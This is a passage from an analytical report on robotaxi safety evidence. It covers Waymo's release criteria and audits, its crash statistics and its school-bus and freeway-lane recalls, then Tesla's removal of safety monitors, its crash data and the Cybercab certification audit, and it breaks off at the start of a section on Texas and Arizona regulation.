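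Judgement can also excuse a bad result. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target delays approval and makes engineers assess how urgently to act. Neither that paper nor the 2025 one names a target that the Safety Board cannot waive. The executives on the board are responsible for the company's growth as well as its safety, and they may be most inclined to waive a target when a launch is already late. A few targets that the board could not waive, such as one for predicted serious injuries, would still leave it plenty to judge. An elaborate review also does not guarantee a correct decision, as Waymo's return to the freeways showed.

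### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can read the criteria and, after a release, examine Waymo's published crash data. The 2025 paper includes no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how strict the criteria are or how narrowly a candidate passed. The papers also give no mileage caps and don't report how often the board has rejected a release or overruled its committee. In 2020 Waymo called its specific collision avoidance scenarios and metrics proprietary.

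Favarò and colleagues explain that the industry and its regulators should agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum values. That is a fair reason not to offer Waymo's targets as a standard for everybody, but it does little to justify keeping them secret, since publishing them would help the discussion Waymo says it wants. Other papers by Waymo staff explain how the company sets some of its benchmarks, but a reader still can't reconstruct a release decision from them.

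Safety experts write the safety case, describing methods they did not develop or run. For each argument, they must record its limitations, any alternatives they rejected, and why they rejected them. The method owners check that the description is accurate, and another reviewer looks for bias. These checks are useful precautions against collecting only favourable evidence. However, the "independent" reviewer also works inside Waymo, and independence from a particular team is much weaker than independence from a company that wants to launch.

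### The outside audits

Waymo has brought in one outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed Waymo's programme for working with police, firefighters and other emergency crews. Waymo (2025) reported audits of its safety case programme and remote assistance.

For the safety case audit, TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies on writing claims, finding evidence for them and managing the process, and interviewed employees to check that they followed these policies. According to Waymo, the programme met all the guidance in a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, and satisfied ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The remote assistance audit covered training and daily practice, included a site visit of several days, and also found that Waymo followed the consortium's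 guidance.

These audits give outsiders some reason to believe that Waymo follows the procedures it describes. But Waymo doesn't claim that TÜV SÜD judged whether its targets were strict enough, repeated any of its tests or agreed that the cars were safe. A company could follow every procedure for writing a safety case and still reach the wrong conclusion. In a checklist for regulators, the Center for Auto Safety (2025), an American consumer group, asks the more demanding question of whether the company's service itself has passed a safety case audit by competent, independent auditors. To answer that, an auditor would need to see Waymo's targets and results and decide whether they justify putting the cars on the road.

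## What has gone wrong at Waymo since 2025?

Outsiders can't check the targets a Waymo release has to meet, but they can look at what the cars do afterwards. The crash record since 2025 is very good. The record is much worse on two errors, illegally passing school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes. The cars repeated both errors after Waymo had taken steps to stop them.

### The crash record

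Waymo's latest comparison of its cars with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company announced the main result on 24 September, which was that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than human drivers did.

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
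|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Any injury, pedestrian crashes | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Any injury, cyclist crashes | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Any injury, motorcycle crashes | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact.

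Chance can't explain the gap, even though Waymo's count is only three. The top of the interval is about nine serious crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. Waymo's edition for December 2025, which covers 170.7 million miles, also implies three, so the count did not rise over the next 100 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes in that distance. Waymo's count may still rise a little, because the company marks a crash as "unknown" in this category when it can't obtain the police report in time.

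The human benchmark consists of police-reported crashes by all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, on surface streets in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo says local mileage figures aren't good enough to build a benchmark from sober drivers or taxi drivers. For injuries of any severity, Waymo also raises the human count, assuming that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

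The size of the reduction also depends heavily on San Francisco. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies fairly little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. With 30% of Waymo's miles, the Bay Area therefore accounts for 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. The reduction is 90% there and 65% in Los Angeles, so an error in the San Francisco benchmark would noticeably change the overall figure.

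Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the underlying data and has put its method through peer review. Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*. Quartz (2026) relayed analysts' doubts about how far the results apply to catastrophic crashes or to roads other than the mapped urban ones the cars use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats per-mile comparisons like Waymo's as stronger evidence than raw crash counts, but stresses that they depend on the benchmark, the geography and the operational design domain. These criticisms are fair, but they don't come close to explaining the gap between 3 and 58.

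A better objection is that many of the cars that crash are empty. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company that worked with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of crash reports and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, and 90% fewer when it compared Waymo only with recent car models. Jang's comparison of crash types, which needs no mileage data, supports the same conclusion but can't show how often the cars crash.

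The comparison has two large gaps. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It also excludes freeways, where it has driven too few miles and where some of its worst driving of 2026 took place.

### School buses

In the autumn of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The bus had its stop arm out and its lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo has to report crashes to the agency, but that requirement doesn't cover a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone.

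The Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to a letter described by The Robot Report. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. In one incident, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

Waymo told NHTSA that it finished updating every affected car on 17 November 2025. On 5 December it announced a voluntary recall and said it believed the recent updates were sufficient. It refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

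The defect allowed cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus to set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had already updated the whole affected fleet before it filed the report on 10 December. Austin's count had reached 20 by that date. Because the update was already complete, the recall took no robotaxis off the road, although Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that it removed 3,067.

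On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. It announced the query three days later. "A majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and the query is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

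The update may have made illegal passes less frequent despite NHTSA's finding, because Waymo's growing fleet and schools watching for violations could both have raised the number of recorded incidents. Suppose the cars made 20 illegal passes in 5 million miles before an update and 30 in 20 million miles after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the rate per mile had fallen by more than 60%. To judge Waymo's actual update, an outsider would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it.

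Waymo's reply is weaker than it sounds, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket, and schools close for much of the summer. Still, the districts had good reason to look for violations, so several school months without a citation are some evidence that the cars improved. Any such improvement would have come months after Waymo declared the remedy complete.

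Waymo had a reasonable argument against a long suspension of service in Austin, but a much weaker one against a short suspension while someone outside the company checked the update, especially as one promised fix had already failed there. Its cars covered about 10.3 million miles in the city in the first half of 2026. If a fifth of those miles fell in the hours when school buses run, suspending service in those hours for a month would have removed about 345,000 miles. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had roughly one more injury crash than its cars over that distance.

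### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during school drop-off. According to NHTSA, the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. Hawkins reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before it hit the child.

Braking from 17 mph to 6 removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, so it probably prevented a much worse collision. But with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, a careful human driver might have been going slower than 17 mph to begin with. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

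Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day and filed the required report five days later, which compares well with Cruise's conduct in 2023. The collision counts as an injury crash but not a serious one, and it leaves Waymo's overall crash record much the same. That record depends partly on how fast the cars go when they can't see what is behind an obstacle.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after driving on California highways for years. By June 2026, its cars had entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). The incidents that most concerned California's regulators took place on 18 May. Some cars had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles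 entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall describes software that might let a car enter a closed zone "and continue driving at speed". Continuing at speed is arguably worse than entering the zone, because a human driver who misses the sign will usually notice the cones, the machinery and the absence of other traffic, and slow down. Waymo promised an update to help its cars avoid construction zones and detect when they were in one.

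The cars then went back to the freeways. Between 1 October and 6 November they drove into closed lanes in eight more incidents, Rivers reported, citing the later recall documents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day another car tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280. Waymo still kept its cars on freeways, and three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

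On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the ban covers both the permit for carrying the public and the one for driverless testing. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. It also noted that these incidents followed the restrictions and corrective actions imposed after May. The ban stays in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

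The DMV seems to have been right to act without waiting for someone to be hurt, and to choose a narrow restriction that still lets Waymo carry passengers on city streets, where its record is strong.

By 17 November Waymo had also paused freeway driving in its other freeway markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance, and stressed that the Route 101 incident had caused no collision or injury. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo still plans to test on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

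On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo had completed the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes. Waymo still had no fix for closed lanes at the end of November, and its driverless cars were still off the freeways in early December.

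### What the recalls have in common

| Filed | What the cars could do | State of the repair when Waymo filed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Set off again while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out | Update already on every affected car |
| 6 May 2026 | Slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road, then drive into the water | No full repair; tighter weather limits and updated maps |
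| June 2026 | Enter a closed freeway construction zone and carry on at speed | No repair; limits on freeway driving |
| 19 November 2026 | Enter a closed freeway lane and carry on | No repair; cars kept off freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | Fail to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals | Update already on every affected car |

In several of these cases the car noticed the hazard and slowed for the water, stopped for the bus or obeyed the officer, but then went on too soon. The recalls may have no common cause, but they could all have resulted from pressure not to block traffic, which Koopman suspected had affected Cruise's software. In its account of the school-bus defect, Waymo mentions features designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles.

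The table also includes two kinds of remedy, software repairs and limits on where the cars can go. In the flood recall, Waymo imposed limits before it had a full repair. NHTSA recorded that every affected car had these interim limits by 20 April 2026, more than two weeks before Waymo filed its recall report. The limits don't depend on the software getting better at judging water, although a sudden flood could still catch a car on a road that the weather limits left open. Keeping cars off freeways is more reliable, because a car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed lane on one.

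A recall commits a manufacturer to providing a remedy, but it isn't evidence that the remedy works. In the school-bus recall, Waymo predicted that a software update would change how its cars behave and described the problem as fixed. NHTSA is now asking whether the update fixed it.

### Few serious crashes, and the same mistake again

Waymo answered the November recalls partly by repeating that its cars outperform comparable human drivers. That is true on city streets, but it has little bearing on the closed lanes. The eleven incidents of October and November caused no collisions, so they would not appear in any count of crashes, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. If one of them had seriously injured a road worker and Waymo had included it, its serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and its headline reduction in such crashes would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

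A rare error barely changes an average over 271 million miles, even if the error is very dangerous. Eleven incidents without a collision don't show that the error is mild, either. If each incident had the same independent chance of ending in a collision, eleven without one would be consistent with a chance as high as 24%. The evidence is probably weaker than that, because cars running the same software on the same road don't fail independently, as the three cars on Route 101 showed.

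Because the cars share software, the number of incidents also grows with the fleet. Claims Journal carried reports in October that Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 cars. If freeway driving grew in proportion and the error rate stayed the same, eleven incidents in six weeks would become about fifty.

Waymo should judge whether it is ready to return by its failures per closed lane encountered, not per mile. By the 3/n rule, if its cars handle 300 varied closures without a mistake, Waymo can be 95% confident that they fail at no more than about 1% of such closures. It could collect those encounters with specialists in the cars, as long as it counted every time a specialist had to take over as a failure. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because a fleet that met 100 closures a night would drive into one of them every night, on average, and road crews would be most at risk.

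## On what evidence did Tesla remove its safety monitors?

Tesla began driverless rides in Austin on 22 January 2026, seven months after it opened its robotaxi service there with safety monitors in the cars. It doesn't appear to have published a target the cars had to reach first, or a result showing they had reached one. Waymo keeps its targets private too, but it publishes its methods and enough data for outsiders to work out a crash rate. When Tesla removed the monitors, it was still withholding its descriptions of its crashes.

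### From monitored rides to the Cybercab

Tesla launched in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The service avoided poor weather and complex intersections and did not carry anyone under 18, CBT News reported. Neowin's *Elon Musk doesn't want you to know Tesla's response* reports that NHTSA had sent Tesla safety questions before the launch, with a 19 June deadline. Tesla replied but asked the agency to withhold every answer from the public as confidential business information, according to Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025).

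Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that in December 2025 Musk called self-driving "pretty much solved" and promised to remove the Austin monitors within "three weeks", and that Tesla began testing cars with nobody in the front seats. Tesla took somewhat longer than three weeks, so someone inside the company may have been holding it to a standard. But a date is not a readiness criterion, and a chief executive who announces one in advance makes it harder for engineers to say that the evidence isn't good enough yet.

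Tesla's first driverless rides used only "a few" cars. Most of the fleet kept its monitors, and videos suggested that staff were following some of the driverless cars in other vehicles, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles*.

Tesla expanded to Dallas and Houston in April 2026, again on a very small scale. That month Musk said that "making sure things are completely safe" was the main limit on expansion. In July Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*).

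That is the closest thing to a published result, and it depends on what "notable" means. By the end of June, Tesla had reported six crashes of driverless cars. In four of them, another vehicle hit the Tesla. Most were trivial, though one car needed a tow with a passenger aboard. Even if "notable" means only crashes that injure someone, 380,000 miles is a short record. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with up to 7.9 such crashes per million miles, which is higher than the human rate in any of the five areas in Waymo's comparison.

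The Cybercab service opened to the public in limited parts of Austin on 3 September. Tesla certified that the car met federal vehicle standards, but those standards mostly cover equipment rather than how well the software drives.

Tesla publishes safety figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software its customers use while watching the road. In one set, reported by TeslaMagz, these cars averaged 5.1 million miles between major collisions, against about 699,000 for all American drivers. These figures are poor evidence for removing a supervisor because they measure the software and a supervising human together. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* identifies other problems in the November 2025 edition. Tesla compared its cars with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old, and counted a crash only if the software had been active in the preceding five seconds, whereas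 federal reporting uses 30.

### Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles

By mid-February 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin. Its cars had driven an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, which gives one crash per 57,000 miles. The 95% Poisson interval, calculated as before, runs from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

Tesla's safety report estimates that the average American driver has one minor collision per 229,000 miles. Over the distance Tesla's robotaxis drove, drivers with that rate would have had 3.5 collisions, and the chance of 14 or more, as the robotaxis had, is about 1 in 50,000. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, concluded that the robotaxis' crash rate was four times that of human drivers. She also gave a figure of eight times, based on one human crash per 500,000 miles, but that benchmark counts only police-reported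 crashes.

Chance can't explain a fourfold gap, but an error in either number might. EVXL traces the mileage to an estimate by Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, who extrapolated from about 700,000 paid miles through November. If "paid" excludes miles driven between riders, the true distance was longer. At least seven of the 14 crashes happened with no passenger aboard, so the crash rate may count crashes on empty trips but not the miles driven on them. If the true mileage were 50% higher, the rate would be one crash per 86,000 miles, which is still far worse than the human figure.

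The human figure is an estimate. Tesla says it first divides the miles driven in the US by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one was towed, which gives a rate of major collisions. It then assumes that all drivers have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as people driving Teslas manually. The result is Tesla's estimate for all drivers, though Gioino describes it as the rate for Tesla drivers. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could raise or lower the figure.

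### The crash descriptions that Tesla withheld

In February nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell how serious the 14 crashes were or who had caused them. Companies must describe each crash in their reports to the agency, and Tesla was the only robotaxi operator that had every description blacked out. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the descriptions became public, because competitors could use them to judge its progress. Tesla has also claimed confidentiality elsewhere, for example in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter about another NHTSA audit.

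The argument is weak for crash descriptions. Waymo and other competitors published theirs, and it's hard to see what they would gain from learning, for example, that a Tesla had scraped its mirror on a tow truck.

Tesla released all 17 descriptions it had filed by then in May 2026, without a clear explanation for the change. This was almost four months after it began removing monitors. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, sorted them by who made contact:

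| Who made contact | First 14 crashes | All 17 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user | 6 | 8 | An SUV crept into a Tesla stopped at a red light; a pedicab clipped a mirror |
| The Tesla, under software control | 7 | 7 | Drove into a metal chain at 6 mph; backed into an electrical pole at 1 mph; hit a dog at 27 mph |
| The Tesla, under a remote operator | 1 | 2 | Drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph |

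Electrek, which had often criticised the secrecy, concluded that the descriptions made Tesla look better. Many of the crashes were clearly someone else's fault, but removing those from Tesla's count doesn't close the gap with human drivers, because the human figure also includes collisions the driver didn't cause. If human drivers cause about half of their collisions, they would have caused 1.75 in 800,000 miles, while Tesla's cars and its remote operator caused eight.

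A better defence of Tesla is that many of the contacts were very slight. Tesla counts collisions automatically from sensors in its customers' cars, and a clipped mirror might not register. For the robotaxis' crash rate to match the human figure, about ten of the 14 crashes would have to be too small to count, which is plausible. Three involved mirrors, two involved kerbs, and five others involved the dog, the pole, a motor scooter, a bus's bicycle rack and the creeping SUV. The remaining four involved the fence, the chain, a car reversing the wrong way in a parking lot, and an SUV that hit a Tesla from behind and left the Tesla's safety monitor in pain. The finding that the robotaxis crashed four times as often as humans may therefore mostly reflect a difference in what gets counted.

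The comparison may also understate how often Tesla's cars would crash without monitors. A monitor was in the car in all 14 crashes, and monitors may have prevented others over the previous seven months by stopping a car in time. Waymo estimates how many crashes monitors prevented in its own testing, but Tesla hasn't published such an estimate, or even how often its monitors intervened.

The injury data are also inconclusive. Two of the 14 crashes caused minor injuries, and one of those led to a hospital visit that Tesla added to its report five months later. Two injury crashes in 800,000 miles are consistent with a true rate of 0.3 to 9 per million miles, which could mean very safe driving or driving worse than the human average. The public record in January could not have shown that the cars were ready to drive without monitors, although it didn't show that they were unready.

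### When a remote operator takes the wheel

The crash descriptions also revealed that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes, which the crash counts had not shown. In July 2025 a safety monitor asked for help because a car wouldn't move forward, and a remote operator drove it into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator took over a stopped car and hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. According to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026), the company had told lawmakers a few months earlier that its staff could drive cars remotely at under 10 mph to move them promptly out of awkward positions.

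A third crash followed in May, about a month after the Houston launch. A remote operator trying to get a stopped car out of a dead-end road drove it into a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reports that there had been five such crashes by October.

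The data include only collisions, so Lambert's point that every remote takeover in them ended in a collision proves very little. Tesla's operators may have freed thousands of other cars without a collision. Tesla doesn't disclose how often they take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate of collisions per takeover.

Still, five crashes at walking or cycling speed suggest that the operators can't always see what is around the car. Waymo's remote staff don't drive its cars. The company does have a tool for moving a stuck car out of a lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, but it told a senator in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

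Tesla's readiness criteria for removing monitors should have covered its remote operators as well as its software. A car without a monitor still needs someone to take over when the software can't continue. Tesla used remote driving for this, and it had already failed twice by the end of January with a monitor in the car.

### Crashes without a monitor

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post by a critic of Tesla, counts 24 crashes of the company's driverless cars in nearly 2 million miles through September.

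| Cars | Miles | Crashes | Miles per crash | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 800,000 (estimate) | 14 | 57,000 | 34,000 to 105,000 |
| Driverless, 22 January to September 2026 | Nearly 2 million | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The intervals overlap too much to show whether the cars did better or worse without monitors. The comparison with human drivers has the same weaknesses as before, except that monitors were no longer there to prevent crashes.

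Both supporters and critics have read too much into single months. Driverless Teslas had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, highlighted a batch of two reports from early summer. In both, another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. That is good news, but a small fleet can easily go a month without causing a crash, and only about 26 cars were active across the three Texas cities in June.

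Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage, but Tesla's July figure suggests otherwise. If the cars had driven 380,000 miles by then and crashed six to nine times, they were crashing once every 42,000 to 63,000 miles. Over roughly the next 1.6 million miles, they crashed 15 to 18 times, or once every 89,000 to 107,000 miles. The counts are too small and the mileages too rough to prove that the cars improved, but they don't support the claim that the cars got worse. Crashes most likely rose in August and September because the fleet had grown. By mid-August, volunteers were tracking 196 driverless Teslas in six cities.

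The Cybercab had eight reported crashes by mid-November, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved test versions with a steering wheel, pedals and a human supervisor, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. The driverless crashes all happened at about 5 mph or less, while a supervised car in Florida collided with another car at 53 mph.

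Loynds describes an Austin crash at 5 mph that sent someone to hospital. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report, both crashes with injuries happened during faster runs with test drivers. Tesla hasn't published separate mileage for the Cybercab, so its crash rate can't be calculated.

Crash figures would also miss cars speeding past schools. In September, NHTSA received a petition, with three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes linked to the allegation. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to investigate. Three videos can't show how common the behaviour is, but as with Waymo and school buses, a car could speed through school zones many times before it hit a child.

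### Can a car without a brake pedal meet the rules?

The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which federal standards generally require. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification on the day the service began. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), there are about 1,000 of the cars, and the audit is examining how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply to them.

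Under self-certification, Tesla didn't need approval before it launched. However, a company with a car that has no manual controls usually asks NHTSA for an exemption, which covers only a limited number of vehicles a year. Tesla had not announced an exemption, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, petitioned the agency and won approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

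On 10 September NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), one concerns a standard requiring the driver to work the brakes with "a foot control". Others cover mirrors, turn signals that switch off as the steering wheel turns back, and whether Tesla fitted temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its reply is a single sentence stating that the whole file is confidential. NHTSA had not announced a decision by early November.

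Tesla may have a sound legal argument. A rule about where a driver's foot must go makes little sense for a car without a driver, and NHTSA is rewriting its standards on brake pedals, mirrors and other equipment. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) points out that the company and the Trump administration want the same outcome and may differ only over timing. NHTSA insists that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes the rewrite.

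The audit concerns equipment standards, such as the rule on foot brakes, so its result won't show whether the Cybercab drives well. But Tesla has treated the legal question much as it treated the removal of its monitors, by acting first and keeping its reasoning private. It has also kept expanding during the audit. In October it planned to add Dallas within a month and deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026).

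### The case for Tesla's slow start

Tesla's defenders can fairly argue that the company has expanded more cautiously than its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted. In July 2025 Musk expected the service to reach half the American population by the end of the year, and he had promised 1,000 cars in Austin within a few months. In February 2026 Austin had about 45. Tesla ran with monitors for seven months before removing them from a few cars. It then expanded to Dallas and Houston, which had about ten active cars between them by June. With so few cars, a Reuters reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a trip that usually takes 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

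Starting small limits the harm if the company has misjudged its cars. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. If Tesla's cars had three times that rate, we would expect about 1.3 such crashes in 2 million driverless miles. Tesla accepted a fairly small total risk in exchange for experience it couldn't get with a monitor aboard. Waymo's mileage caps follow the same reasoning.

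This is a good argument for Tesla's first steps, but it weakens as the fleet grows, because the low mileage that limited the harm also limits what Tesla can have learned about serious crashes. Human drivers would have about a 65% chance of driving 2 million miles without a serious crash, so a clean record over that distance would be little evidence of how the cars would do over 50 million.

A slow rollout is a release threshold only if some result would stop it. Musk says safety holds Tesla back, and that may be true, but a company whose software wasn't good enough to go faster would have expanded at the same pace. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what each step required. Tesla probably had much better evidence than it released. By January it had seven months of experience with monitors, and it could have published how often they stopped a car, what the car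 would otherwise have done, and how rare those stops had to be before Tesla removed the monitors.

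## What can regulators require before and after a launch?

Tesla needed no regulator's permission to remove the safety monitors from its first Austin cars in January 2026. Texas did not yet issue permits for driverless cars, and the federal government doesn't approve car models before companies put them on the road. In California, Tesla would have needed permits from two agencies, and its cars there still carry a human supervisor.

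| Authority | Before driverless rides | What companies must report | How officials can stop the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Staged testing, a safety case, and permits from the DMV and the CPUC | Crashes, mileage, system failures, stranded cars, hard braking and ride data | Restrict or suspend a permit |
| Texas | Since May 2026, a state authorisation based on the company's own assurances | Little beyond the reports required after any crash | Restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation |
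| Arizona | A written statement and a plan for police | Little beyond the reports required after any crash | The governor suspended Uber's testing in 2018 |
| US federal government | The company's own declaration that the vehicle meets equipment standards | Crashes that meet set criteria | Order a recall after finding a defect |
| Great Britain, under its 2024 Act | Government authorisation against a statutory safety standard | Whatever the authorisation requires | Change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

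### California's two sets of permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulates the cars through separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment, which a company has to earn in that order. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates the ride service. Under rules the CPUC adopted in 2020, a company starts with a pilot in which it can't charge fares. Before it can charge for driverless rides, it needs the DMV's deployment permit and the CPUC's approval of a plan for protecting passengers.

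The California DMV revised its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. A company must now complete 50,000 miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

The mileage requirement is easy to meet. Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in a little over two hours. At the human rate of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, a company would expect 0.19 crashes in the 100,000 miles of both stages. A car that crashed five times as often as a human driver would still have about a 39% chance of finishing both stages without a crash. The requirement can screen out a car that crashes very often, but most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case. The DMV's summary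 of the rules doesn't include a crash rate that a company must demonstrate in that case.

The rules for after launch are stronger. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), since 1 July police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, and the company has 72 hours to respond. These notices give the DMV a record of errors that don't appear in crash data, such as passing a stopped school bus. Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and start moving their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order.

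The rules also let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs, where and how fast they drive, and in what weather. In 2023 the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and two months later it suspended the company's driverless permits. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue. A regulator will probably act sooner if it can impose a narrow restriction, because a mistake would do the public less harm.

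### Texas and Arizona

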